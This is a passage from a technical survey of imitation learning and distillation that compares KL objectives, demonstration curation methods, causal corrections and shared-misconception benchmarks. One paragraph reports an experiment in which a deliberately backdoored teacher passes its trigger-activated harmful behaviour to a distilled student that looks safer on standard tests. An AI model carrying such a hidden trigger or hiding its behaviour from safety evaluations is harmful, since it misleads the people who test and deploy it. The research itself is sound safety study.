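Piskorz and colleagues tested whether a student picks up a teacher's incidental habits. They told the teacher to reason in Spanish in every answer and counted how often the student then answered in Spanish. A student trained on teacher-written text, or with forward KL, switched to Spanish almost completely. One trained on its own outputs with reverse KL mostly kept to English.

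They suggest that a teacher reading the student's English text still gives an English continuation a reasonable probability. Reverse KL only requires the student's words to be plausible under the teacher's distribution, so it puts little pressure on the student to change language. If that is right, the protection has two conditions: the student must already have a good alternative, and the teacher must give that alternative a reasonable probability when the student uses it. A stylistic habit can meet both. A firmly held false belief fails the second, because the teacher gives the right answer a low probability whoever writes the sentence before it. It also fails the first if the student doesn't know the right answer.

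Other evidence confirms that training a student on its own outputs does not always filter out the teacher's errors. Song and Zheng describe an experiment with a teacher deliberately corrupted to behave harmfully when a prompt contained a trigger. A clean student was distilled from this teacher on the student's own outputs, using prompts that included the trigger. The student learned the harmful behaviour but refused ordinary harmful requests more often than before, so a standard safety test would have shown an improvement.

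The student's mistakes can also make the teacher's feedback less reliable. After the student writes a wrong step, the teacher may either correct it or continue as if it were right, and its probability distribution has a peak for each. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) argues that the correction dominates the loss under forward KL, which weights each continuation by the teacher's probability. Under reverse KL, the wrong continuation dominates because the student tends to write it, so the teacher may reinforce an error even when it can produce the right answer.

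#### What remains for later training

Reverse KL also leaves less variety for later training to use. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with long answers, it drove the entropy of the students' word choices close to zero and often pushed answers towards the maximum length. Its accuracy advantage disappeared when a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right. Piskorz and colleagues found that students trained with forward KL gained more from repeated attempts, even where the two objectives gave equal results on a single attempt.

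The difference grew when Zhao and colleagues then trained some of the students with a reward for correct answers. The best student trained with reverse KL fell from about 45% to 36% on a set of competition problems, while its forward-KL counterpart rose from about 40% to 45%. A reward can only strengthen behaviour that a student still produces, and a student that has settled on one way of solving problems produces few alternatives.

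### Which objective for which error

A developer who doesn't know whether a bad behaviour is in the minority should normally begin with forward KL and a learner flexible enough to represent several modes. The learner will copy the bad behaviour about as often as the demonstrators show it, but it will also keep the good behaviour, and later training with a reward can make the good behaviour more frequent. Reverse KL makes more sense once the developer has measured outcomes and found that the most common behaviour is the right one, or when the learner must be so simple that forward KL would put it between two modes.

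The table uses the two-group example, and its last row assumes a reward gap of 1 and a regularisation strength of 0.5. The only exception in the evidence above for errors that every demonstrator makes is a learner that already acts well, trains on its own outputs with reverse KL, and has a teacher that accepts those outputs.

| Training | Bad behaviour in the minority (20%) | Bad behaviour in the majority (80%) | Bad behaviour universal |
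|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, single bell curve | Acts at 0.2, between the groups | Acts at 0.8, between the groups | Copies it |
| Reverse KL, single bell curve | Drops it, unless training starts too close to it | Adopts it, unless training starts close to the good behaviour | Copies it |
| Either direction, flexible learner, training complete | Acts badly 20% of the time | Acts badly 80% of the time | Always acts badly |
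| Flexible learner, then a reward that detects the error | Acts badly 3% of the time | Acts badly 35% of the time | Always acts badly |

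## Weighting or removing low-quality demonstrations

Behavioural cloning normally counts every recorded action equally. A developer who knew which actions were mistakes could have the learner minimise a weighted loss instead:

−Σ *w*(*s*, *a*) log *q*(*a*)

The sum runs over the recorded actions, *w*(*s*, *a*) is the weight of action *a* in situation *s*, and *q*(*a*) is the learner's probability of taking that action. A weight of zero removes the action from the data. Developers rarely know which actions are mistakes, so they base the weights on visible signs of quality. Some of these signs reveal an error that demonstrators share, but weighting by others gives that error more influence.

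In a small example, ten drivers repeatedly pass a junction with four exits. A misleading sign sends nine of them down exit B every time. The tenth knows the road and always takes exit A, the correct one. A policy trained on all ten drivers by ordinary behavioral cloning takes exit A 10% of the time if it samples from its learned action distribution.

### Agreement with the other demonstrations

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, weight each recorded action by the probability that previously cloned policies give it. They split the recordings into five sets, clone a policy from each, and average the five policies' probabilities for each action. They then train again, using these averages as weights. Their experiments use five rounds of training, and the first is ordinary cloning.

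If a learner can represent any distribution, minimising the weighted loss makes its probability of an action proportional to how often the demonstrators take that action, multiplied by the weight. For an action they take with frequency *p*, the learner's probability is *p* after the first round, proportional to *p*² after the second, and proportional to *p*⁵ after the fifth. Five rounds therefore have the same effect as sampling from an ordinary clone at a temperature of 0.2.

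The table gives the learner's chance of taking the correct exit, first if the nine drivers choose among the four exits at random and then if they all follow the sign.

| Round | Nine choose at random | Nine all take exit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | 41% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 68% | 0.002% |

When the nine follow the sign, the reweighting all but silences the only driver who is right.

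Sasaki and Yamashina assume that the expert acts suboptimally with a small probability that is the same in every situation. Their tests match that assumption. They trained programs to control simulated walking robots, then replaced some of the programs' actions with bad ones. In one comparison with random replacements, on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (the original program), a single clone averaged 0.20, an average of five clones 0.44, and the reweighted policy 0.75. In another, they pooled recordings whose share of random actions ranged from 5% to 100%, so more than half of all the actions were random. The reweighted policy still matched the original program on all three tasks, because random actions are spread over many alternatives.

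One test used an error with a fixed direction: the bad action was always zero. The method did worse than with random replacements, and Sasaki and Yamashina suggest that the highest peak in the data may have been near zero. As with reverse KL, the method can learn a consistent error instead of scattered good actions, even when the error is in the minority. The errors in this test still came at random moments. Sasaki and Yamashina note that real errors usually depend on the situation, and they leave that case to future work.

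In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) tried a related weighting on demonstrations with no added noise. The demonstrations mixed several strategies, all of which had worked for the demonstrator. The weighting favoured demonstrations that the policy already predicted well, but the strategies that were easy to predict were not necessarily reliable. It helped on one of two simulated tasks. On the other, putting a square nut on a peg, the success rate was 79.2% with the weighting and 79.9% without it.

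### Changing the actions instead of weighting them

If every demonstrator is slightly wrong everywhere, no weighting of the demonstrations will produce the right action, because the data don't contain it. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) therefore lets the learner imitate actions that no demonstrator took. The method samples alternatives within a radius Δ of each recorded action, weights each by the current policy's probability of taking it relative to the others in that radius, and trains the policy on the weighted alternatives.

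The loss is lowest when the policy confidently picks one action within the radius Δ, and it makes little difference which. A neural network tends to give similar outputs in similar situations, so training favours the actions that fit one smooth policy. At Δ = 0 the method is ordinary cloning. If Δ is large enough to cover every possible action, any deterministic policy has the lowest loss, even if its actions are bad. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5, with actions scaled to a maximum length of 1, and higher values for less experienced demonstrators.

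Sagheb and Losey's synthetic demonstrations all had errors centred on the best action, so the demonstrations they also collected from 20 people are a better test. After a few minutes of practice, each person drove through a simulated intersection, balanced a pole on a cart, raced a car, and steered a real robot arm that played air hockey. In the intersection and pole tests, the method scored 10% and 39% higher than ordinary cloning, and 9% and 38% higher than Sasaki and Yamashina's reweighting. The air-hockey robot hit the puck more often than robots trained with any of the three other methods. But Sagheb and Losey did not measure how much the 20 people's errors had in common, so the whole gain could have come from smoothing out random errors.

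The method cannot detect an error like the crooked camera's. A policy that always aims 2 cm to the right of the slot is just as smooth as one that aims at the slot, and if both lie within the radius of the demonstrations, the loss does not favor the accurate one.

When demonstrators act in two separate ways, the learner can end up doing something nobody demonstrated. Suppose nine demonstrators choose action 1, the tenth correctly chooses 0, and Δ is 0.4. A clone that minimises squared error outputs 0.9. For a learner that outputs a narrow bell curve, the counterfactual loss is lowest near 0.6, the edge of the nine demonstrators' range closest to the tenth. The tenth therefore has more influence than under ordinary cloning, but the learner still doesn't match either demonstrated action. Sagheb and Losey warn against using the method when a task needs several distinct ways of acting or when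 demonstrators have different goals.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Recordings often include who made them, and this extra information can help. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use it in a method called ILEED. It gives each person a skill level ρ between 0 and 1 in each situation, and models that person's choices as a mixture of the best policy π and pure chance:

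probability of action *a* = ρ × π(*a*) + (1 − ρ)/(number of actions)

ILEED computes ρ from two lists of numbers, one for the person's skills and one for how much each skill matters in the situation. It multiplies matching entries, adds the products and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy and both lists together to make the recordings as probable as possible. For numerical actions, lower skill means the actions spread more widely around the same centre.

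In this model, an unskilled person is erratic but never consistently wrong. One explanation of the choices at the junction is that exit B is correct, the nine drivers are perfectly skilled, and the tenth chooses at random. Under this explanation, the ten drivers' choices in one round have a probability of 1/4, the chance that the tenth takes exit A. Under the true ranking, the tenth driver is perfectly skilled and the model treats the other nine as choosing at random, which gives a probability of (1/4)⁹. The false explanation is 65,536 times more probable after one round, and the ratio grows by the same factor with every further round. ILEED therefore always takes exit B, whereas an ordinary clone takes the correct exit, A, 10% of the time.

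ILEED can identify one competent demonstrator among ten if the other nine do not agree with each other. In one of Beliaev and colleagues' tests, set in a simulated grid with obstacles, nine of the ten demonstrators acted at random 99% of the time. ILEED scored 0.91 and ordinary cloning scored 0.18, where a perfect score is about 1. If the nine had shared a mistake, the same calculation would have picked out the wrong demonstrators.

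Results on human data were more modest. Six operators of varying ability steered a robot arm to put a nut on a rod. Averaged over seven combinations of their recordings, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time and a strong cloning method 61.6%. When trained on all six operators' recordings, both succeeded 78.0% of the time. In chess endgames, ILEED ranked five groups of players in the correct order of rating without seeing the ratings, although its skill estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933. Better players were evidently more predictable in these endgames, which had only kings and pawns, but they may not be in positions where most players share a misconception.

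The evidence that ILEED can identify which demonstrators are skilled in which situations is also limited. Beliaev and colleagues estimated skill separately for each kind of situation in only one experiment, because separate estimates had not improved results in the others, including those with human data. In that experiment, each of three simulated demonstrators was expert at one task and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When the demonstrators acted correctly at least half the time outside their own task, ILEED scored slightly below the best demonstrator.

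### Consistent movement

A demonstrator who pauses, wavers and changes approach is hard to copy. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) explain in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* that this matters because a cloned policy's small errors carry it into unfamiliar situations. They prove an upper bound on how far the situations a learner visits can drift from those the demonstrator visited. The bound adds up the mismatch between the learner's and the demonstrator's actions at each time step, weighted by the number of steps left, so in a 100-step task a mismatch at the first step counts 100 times as much as the same mismatch at the last. In several human data sets, they found that less consistent actions often went with worse policies.

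This makes consistency a good sign that a clone will stay close to its demonstrator. It does not show whether the demonstrator is right, because Belkhale and colleagues define quality by distance from the demonstrator's behaviour. All ten drivers at the junction are perfectly consistent, so scoring them one at a time cannot tell them apart. Scoring the pooled recordings would make the tenth driver look like the source of the inconsistency.

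A real-robot test in *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. The robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations it slid the bin into place, and in the rest it picked the bin up and repositioned it first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and always failed.

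An earlier method, DemInf, which favours varied but predictable demonstrations, did not fix this. It rated the pick-and-place movements as lower quality because they varied more, and the retrained policy kept sliding. Nobody had added noise to these demonstrations. Sliding was not a mistake when the operators recorded it, but it failed when the trained policy used it. Because sliding was common and consistent, a measure of consistency favoured it.

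### Whether the robot succeeds

A developer can avoid this problem by running the trained policy and checking whether it succeeds. Agia and colleagues do this with influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a policy's probability of taking an action would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. For each trial run, their method adds up a demonstration's influence on the robot's actions and reverses the sign of the total if the run failed. It then averages these totals across runs, and the developer removes the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

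On the bin task, this raised the success rate from zero to between 84% and 88%, using 25 trial runs. Although every run of the original policy had failed, the method could still trace the failures to the sliding demonstrations. In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. The operators' choices happened to correlate with the background colour, and the robot had learned to follow the colour. Curation raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. The faults in both tasks followed a pattern, so these results are much more relevant to shared error than tests with added noise.

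The demonstrations that people rated highest did not always produce the best policies. On simulated tasks with human demonstrations, DemInf selected the highest-rated ones, but policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. On one of these tasks, the policy got worse no matter which demonstrations the researchers removed.

Chen and colleagues use a simpler method, Demo-SCORE. They train a policy on all the demonstrations, run it at several stages of training, and train a small classifier to predict from the robot's position whether a run will succeed. They discard demonstrations that pass through positions the classifier associates with failure. On four real-robot tasks, success rates rose by 15 to 40 percentage points. On a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the success rate rose from zero to 20% using demonstrations from both experts and crowdsourced operators.

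Every demonstration Chen and colleagues used had succeeded, so the usual practice of discarding failed attempts would have removed nothing. But the robot could not reliably repeat some of the demonstrated techniques, such as gripping a pen by the edge of its cap. In simulation, Demo-SCORE removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture. It can therefore discard most of a dataset, which agreement-based weighting is designed not to do.

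Demo-SCORE needs some successful runs to learn from. If a policy at the junction takes the correct exit 10% of the time, there is a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) that none of 25 runs will succeed. The risk is greater if training has dropped the rarer behaviour. In the bin task, a third of the demonstrations used the better strategy but the policy never did, so Demo-SCORE could not run.

*Quality over Quantity* (2026) also scores demonstrations with influence functions, and reports 86.7% success on a real robot, against 56.7% for the best alternative. In *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) select robot data without training on the candidates. They start with a few demonstrations of a new task and look for recordings of other tasks on which an existing policy makes similar errors. Their success rates were comparable to those of methods that estimate each recording's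 effect by training on it. However, all other recordings are judged against the few demonstrations of the new task, so a mistake in all of those demonstrations would affect which recordings are selected.

### Labels for ways of acting

If a robot hands over a knife blade-first, a check that records only completion would count the handover as a success. Someone has to specify that the handle should come first and label the demonstrations accordingly. A developer can then delete the unwanted demonstrations and retrain. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative that edits the policy after training.

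They first train a classifier to recognise each labelled way of acting from the policy's internal features or predicted actions. They then adjust the policy with two losses. One is ordinary cloning on the acceptable examples, which preserves the robot's skill. The other, applied to unacceptable examples, falls as the classifier gives more probability to an acceptable way of acting. They use the second loss only where the classifier gives the unwanted behaviour less than a 50% probability, because pushing a robot towards another approach after it has committed to one mostly spoils the movement. The edit takes fewer than 500 training steps, and the classifier is not needed afterwards.

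Wang and colleagues count a run as successful only if the robot completes the task in an acceptable way. On four simulated tasks, the edit raised the success rate from 40% to 84% on average, close to the 88% from retraining on filtered data. Both losses were necessary. When a four-legged robot had to go round an obstacle on a chosen side, the full method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 49% for only cloning the acceptable examples and 27% for using only the second loss.

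This method does not depend on which behaviour is more common. In one task with four routes, the original policy took each of the three rarer routes in about 11% of runs on average, close to the tenth driver's share. After editing for each of the four routes in turn, the policy completed the task by the chosen route in 51% to 96% of runs. The tests used distinct, correctly labelled behaviours and no added noise, so they do not show how well the method works with wrong labels or with a bias too slight to form a separate category. If the person labelling the exits also believes the misleading sign, the edit will remove the correct exit.

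An edited policy still needs checking. In the knife test, Wang and colleagues edited a real robot's policy so that it would offer the handle. The robot completed 15 of 20 handovers, but 3 of those 15 were still blade-first. The researchers describe their method as a way to control behaviour, not as a certified safety measure.

### How much weight the accurate demonstrator should get

Suppose that outside measurement has shown who is right. The obvious step is to remove everyone else, but that also removes the benefit of averaging. Take ten gripper operators who each give 20 demonstrations. Nine use the crooked camera, with its 2 cm offset, and one uses a straight camera. As before, habits and slips give each operator's average a variance of 1.45 cm². If the accurate operator's recordings get a total weight of *w* and the others share the rest equally, the learner's mean squared error is:

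(1 − *w*)² × (2² + 1.45/9) + *w*² × 1.45

| Weight on the accurate operator | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| 0% (her recordings removed) | 2.04 cm |
| 10% (everyone equal) | 1.84 cm |
| 74% (lowest error) | 1.04 cm |
| 100% (the other nine removed) | 1.20 cm |

Removing the nine is much better than weighting everyone equally, but keeping them at a low weight is better still, because their recordings help average out her habit and slips. If the camera's offset were only 1 cm, removing them would raise the typical miss from 0.98 cm with equal weighting to 1.20 cm. Removal and equal weighting are equally good at an offset of about 1.3 cm. A developer therefore needs to know the size of a shared error, as well as who makes it, before deciding whether to discard the recordings that contain it.

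## Correcting errors that all demonstrators share

When all demonstrators share a tendency, the recordings look the same whether it is a mistake or the best action, so a developer who wants to correct such a mistake needs other information. That information can come from outcomes, from knowledge of what disturbed the demonstrations, or from someone who can tell whether an answer is right. These sources correct different errors. For example, knowing how a disturbance behaves would not reveal that the gripper's camera is crooked.

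### Training on outcomes instead of decisions

A developer can keep the recorded situations but train the network to predict what happened instead of what the expert decided. Radiologists, for example, grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago from studies of white British patients. If the scale omits a cause of pain, every radiologist who follows it misses that cause, and so does a network trained on their grades.

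Researchers trained a network to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee, rather than the radiologist's grade. They trained it on about 25,000 X-rays of 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on average. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only 9% of the original gap. The network's score accounted for 43%. Much of the unexplained pain therefore had visible signs in the X-rays that the standard grading scale left out. A network that reproduced the grades perfectly would have accounted for only 9%.

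The network was still a weak predictor, explaining 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. Much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data.

A network trained to predict an outcome can also learn the wrong patterns. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which models used X-rays from the same collection to "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Knees contain no such information, so the models must have used incidental patterns in the images. The researchers who predicted pain checked for some shortcuts, such as differences between clinics, and found no sign of them. However, they could not say which features of the knee their network used.

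### A model of judges and a model of defendants

Bail decisions allow a more direct comparison because researchers have used the same records to train one model on the decisions and another on the outcomes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court.

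The outcome model predicted each defendant's risk of failing to appear from information such as the current charge and the criminal record. Judges released almost half of the defendants in the model's riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. In a simulation that released as many people as the judges did, but chose them by predicted risk, failures to appear fell by 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed about 42% fewer people with the same number of failures to appear.

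The second model predicted the judges' decisions, which makes it a behavioural clone. Kleinberg and colleagues ranked defendants by the clone's predicted probability that a judge would jail them, and selected the highest-ranked for jail. The clone beat the judges it imitated, as Goldberg's formulas beat their clinicians. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. With the same increase in jailing, the clone's selections would have reduced failures to appear by 13.4%. Models of individual judges also did better than the judges themselves, so the gain did not come only from pooling many people's opinions.

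Overall, the clone achieved roughly half of the outcome model's improvement, through consistency. It could not achieve the rest because it learned the judges' collective ranking of defendants, which was wrong.

That interpretation assumes that the judges were trying only to prevent failures to appear. If they also had other aims, those would account for part of the gap between the two models. Kleinberg and colleagues tested several possibilities. Choosing defendants by their risk of failing to appear also reduced re-arrests for violent crime by 15%, so the judges were not giving up court appearances for the sake of public safety. Holding the number of black and Hispanic defendants in jail at the judges' level removed almost none of the gain. The records did not include defendants' jobs or families, which some judges may consider.

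A 1981 experiment in Philadelphia provides indirect evidence about such unrecorded aims. Eight of the 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. Judges who were already weighing everything correctly would have had little reason to change their decisions, although some may have deferred to an official recommendation.

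### Outcomes that nobody observed

Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, so the outcome model can learn only from defendants whom judges released. Judges see things that aren't in the records.

Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo that judges notice but the data omit. Suppose 40 of 100 young defendants have one and judges jail all 40. If 10% of the other 60 fail to appear in court, the model learns that young defendants have a 10% risk. If half of the 40 would have failed to appear, releasing all 100 would lead to 26 failures instead of the 10 that the model predicts. The same problem arises in robotics when operators avoid a movement because they can see it is dangerous. The recordings contain no failures from that movement, so a model of outcomes may underestimate its risk.

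One solution is to compare decisions only where the outcomes are known. In New York, the judge who hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges and used the model to choose which of them to jail hypothetically. Because all of these people had been released, the researchers never had to guess whether someone in jail would have appeared in court. Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the lenient ones and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. The model would have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more, starting with the riskiest defendants.

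This method can evaluate only policies that are stricter than the most lenient judges. Evaluating a policy that releases people whom judges jailed requires an assumption about how those people would behave. The main simulation assumed that they would behave like released defendants with similar records. As a check, Kleinberg and colleagues made the most pessimistic assumption, that every defendant whom the lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear. Failures to appear still fell by about 14%, which is 58% of the 24.7% reduction in the main simulation. The conclusion that the judges made avoidable mistakes holds under this assumption, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on unobserved outcomes.

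Judges' unrecorded information might also be a reason to let them overrule the model. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could do so. It found that 90% of these judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most made override decisions no better than random. The remaining 10% matter for training a learner because their decisions may contain information that the outcome model lacks. But a developer needs outcomes to identify them, since a decision alone doesn't show whether the override was good.

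### When the wind keeps blowing

A developer who understands how a disturbance behaves can correct the error it causes without using outcomes. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) consider a pilot trying to fly a small drone straight in gusty wind. The gusts average to zero over the flight, but each one lasts several recorded steps.

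Suppose that at each step the pilot steers back half of the drone's distance from the intended line. Each gust shifts the drone at two consecutive steps, and the recording includes the wind's push as part of the action. With *s* for the drone's distance to the right of the line in metres, *a* for the recorded sideways movement and *u* for the gusts, which are independent of one another and have a standard deviation of 1 m:

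*a*ₜ = −0.5*s*ₜ + *u*ₜ + *u*ₜ₋₁

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ + *a*ₜ

Like the gusts on the robot's arm described earlier, a gust that moves the drone to the right is still pushing it at the next step, so the corrections at positions on the right are smaller than the pilot intended.

The mean of *s*² is 4, and the mean of *s* times the gusts in the current action is 1, because they share one gust. Dividing the second mean by the first gives a distortion of 1/4, which least squares adds to the pilot's true response of −0.5, so the estimate is −0.25. The clone therefore steers back only a quarter of the distance. More recordings would make this estimate more precise but no closer to −0.5. In the same wind, the pilot is typically 2 m from the line and the clone 2.8 m.

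#### Earlier positions as instruments

The remedy comes from econometrics. An instrumental variable is a quantity that affects the input to a prediction but has no connection with the disturbance. Swamy and colleagues use the drone's position one step earlier. It meets the three conditions for an instrument:

- It is independent of the gust that distorts the current position and action, because that gust had not yet moved the drone.
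- It helps to predict the current position.
- It affects the pilot's current action only through the current position.

This works because the gusts average out across moments when the drone was in the same place one step earlier. If the drone was 4 m to the right, the gusts since then were as likely to come from the left as from the right. On average, it is now 3 m to the right and the recorded action is 1.5 m to the left, which is half the distance. If the drone was 4 m to the left, both averages have the opposite sign. A line through the two pairs of averages has a slope of −0.5, which is the pilot's true response.

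If we instead average over all moments when the drone is currently 3 m to the right, the correction is only 0.75 m. A drone that far to the right has often just caught a gust that is still pushing it that way.

Swamy and colleagues propose two algorithms for nonlinear policies. DoubIL first trains an ordinary clone, then runs it in a simulator from each earlier state to generate a new version of the current state with fresh noise. It then trains a second policy to predict the recorded action from this simulated state, which no longer contains the gust that affected the action. ResiduIL does not need a simulator. It trains a second network to predict the learner's errors from the earlier state, and adjusts the learner until those errors are no longer predictable.

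Swamy and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated lander and two simulated walking robots, using trained programs as experts and adding noise that lasted two steps. Both came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did, and on the walking robots they nearly matched the expert's performance with enough data. The noise had exactly the form that the algorithms assume, so the results show that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how often real disturbances satisfy those assumptions.

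Comparing the corrected policy with an ordinary clone also tests for persistent noise. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with ideal estimates, the difference between the two policies in a given state equals the average disturbance in that state. When the drone is 4 m to the right, the clone steers back 1 m and the corrected policy 2 m. The 1 m difference is the average push that the wind is still giving a drone in that position.

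#### How long the noise lasts

The position one step earlier is a valid instrument only if each gust affects no more than two actions. If gusts affect three, the gust that moved the drone to its earlier position also affects the current action, so the developer must use the position from another step back. In the drone example, the correlation with the current position falls from 0.75 one step back to 0.38 two steps back and 0.19 three steps back. A weaker correlation makes the estimate less precise, so persistent noise requires more data.

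In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose which earlier state to use as the instrument, based on the recordings. For each earlier state, they fit a policy using that state as the instrument and subtract the policy's prediction from the recorded action. If the instrument is valid, the difference should be independent of that state. Given enough recordings, the method picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time on all three simulated tasks.

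Invalid instruments provably pass the test too if every relationship is linear and all the noise is normally distributed. In the drone example, this happens if the gusts are normally distributed, and the developer would then need another source of information about how long gusts last.

The operator may also see something that the recordings omit. Shao and colleagues, whose model combines this problem with persistent noise, give the example of airline staff who set ticket prices. The staff know about holidays and local events that are missing from the data, while changes in operating costs affect prices without their knowledge. The learner should respond to the holidays and events but ignore the cost changes. Shao and colleagues let the policy use the history of prices and demand to infer what the staff probably knew. Their instrument is the part of that history from before the current noise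 began.

On the simulated ticket task and three simulated robots, their method came closer to the expert than cloning or ResiduIL. Using the history without correcting for the noise did little better than ordinary cloning. Their method's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. On the ticket task, it had nearly disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps, because a history that old contains little information about current events.

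Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, use a causal diagram instead of an instrument. In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot crosses a maze in the wind. The wind also disturbs its compass, so during training the compass readings correlate with certain turns. A cloned policy that uses the compass walks into walls when the wind changes. The diagram shows that the compass has no effect on the robot's movement, and the method removes it from the policy's inputs.

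Their two algorithms reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored the diagram almost always failed. Removing the misleading inputs was not enough on long tasks, because small errors still built up. A simple clone with the right inputs reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze and 71% in a large one. The developer also has to supply the diagram, and a mistake in it could remove a useful input or keep a harmful one.

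#### Why a constant error survives

These methods all recover what the demonstrator meant to do, but the crooked camera changes that intention. Suppose the drone's display shows the intended line 2 m too far to the right. The pilot steers towards the wrong line, and the recorded action becomes −0.5(*s*ₜ − 2) plus the gusts. An instrument separates the pilot's response from the gusts, but the 2 m offset is part of the response. Because the offset is the same in every recording, no earlier position can predict it or separate it from the pilot's aim.

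The typical distance from the true line, in the same wind, is:

| Policy | Accurate display | Display 2 m off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone | 2.8 m | 3.5 m |
| Policy corrected with an instrument | 2.0 m | 2.8 m |

The corrected policy is better in both cases, but with the faulty display it holds the wrong line more steadily. These methods treat any constant part of the disturbance as part of the expert's policy. They also cannot correct an offset that varies with position, such as one from a display that exaggerates distances. Correcting either kind of offset requires someone to check where the drone really is.

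### Misconceptions in human text

Language models have a similar problem with misconceptions. If most people who write about a subject believe something false, a model that predicts their text well will repeat it. TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, measures this with 817 questions that people often get wrong, in 38 categories such as health, law and finance. One question is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The popular but false answer is that they get arthritis.

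The best model in the original tests gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other tests. We would expect this from imitation, because a larger network predicts human text more accurately, including the false parts. Many of the benchmark's questions were kept because the largest version of GPT-3 got them wrong, which counted against that model, but other families of models showed the same trend.

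That trend applies to models trained only to predict text. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before training on human feedback, and much better afterwards. The model had already learned much of what it needed from predicting text, since its training text also includes correct accounts of knuckle-cracking. Feedback changed which of the available answers it gave. This is easier than correcting the errors caused by the crooked camera, because there the actions in every recording are wrong on average.

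TruthfulQA scores can be misleading because the wording of an answer can reveal whether it is true. In the original multiple-choice version, a simple set of rules could in theory choose the right answer 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version meant to prevent this. Models scored about the same on both versions, which suggests that they had not relied much on the wording cues.

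The problem did not go away completely. *Judging by the Cover* describes a statistical model that can tell true answers from false ones on a two-choice version of the test, again without the question. It uses six features of the text, including how long an answer is, how much it hedges and whether it opens with a negation. Such cues are probably hard to avoid in a test of misconceptions, because the true answer is often a denial of the popular one. They matter even more if a developer uses the questions for training, because a learner could then earn a high reward by denying things cautiously, much as the X-ray models found patterns that had nothing to do with knees.

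#### Raters with the same misconception

Human feedback corrects a misconception only if the people giving the feedback don't share it. Suppose a model gives the popular false answer half the time and the true answer otherwise, and 70% of raters prefer the false one. Developers commonly turn preferences into rewards by taking the logarithm of the odds, which here gives the false answer an advantage of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The KL-penalised training described earlier, with a regularisation strength of 0.5, then raises the false answer's share from 50% to 84%.

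The feedback has made the model worse, but its developers may not notice, because its approval rating will have gone up if they evaluate it with similar raters. Adding more raters from the same population would only measure the 70% more precisely.

If the raters first consult a reliable source and 80% of them then prefer the true answer, the same training reduces the false answer's share to 6%. So the developer gains more from informing raters than from hiring more of them. Some subjects allow checks that do not depend on raters' beliefs, such as running tests on a program or using a proof checker to confirm that a proof follows from the stated axioms. But people still decide what to test or prove, and a team that misunderstands a task can write tests that accept programs with the same mistake.

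### Measuring the gripper's offset

Correcting the gripper's shared error takes very little outside information. The learner trained on 500 recordings by 25 operators with the crooked camera typically misses by 2.01 cm. Suppose the developer lets it place a few parts and measures how far each one lands from the slot. The learner always aims at the same point, and the robot's placements scatter around that point with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, so the average of *n* measured misses estimates the offset with a typical error of 0.5/√*n* cm. The developer then subtracts this average from the learner's aim.

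| Measured placements | Typical error in the aim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.01 cm |
| 1 | 0.50 cm |
| 5 | 0.22 cm |
| 20 | 0.11 cm |

A million more recordings with the same camera would leave the error at 2 cm. Five measurements reduce it to 0.22 cm, slightly less than the 0.24 cm that the original 500 recordings would have given with a straight camera. The correction removes the camera's offset and the remaining error from the operators' habits and slips.

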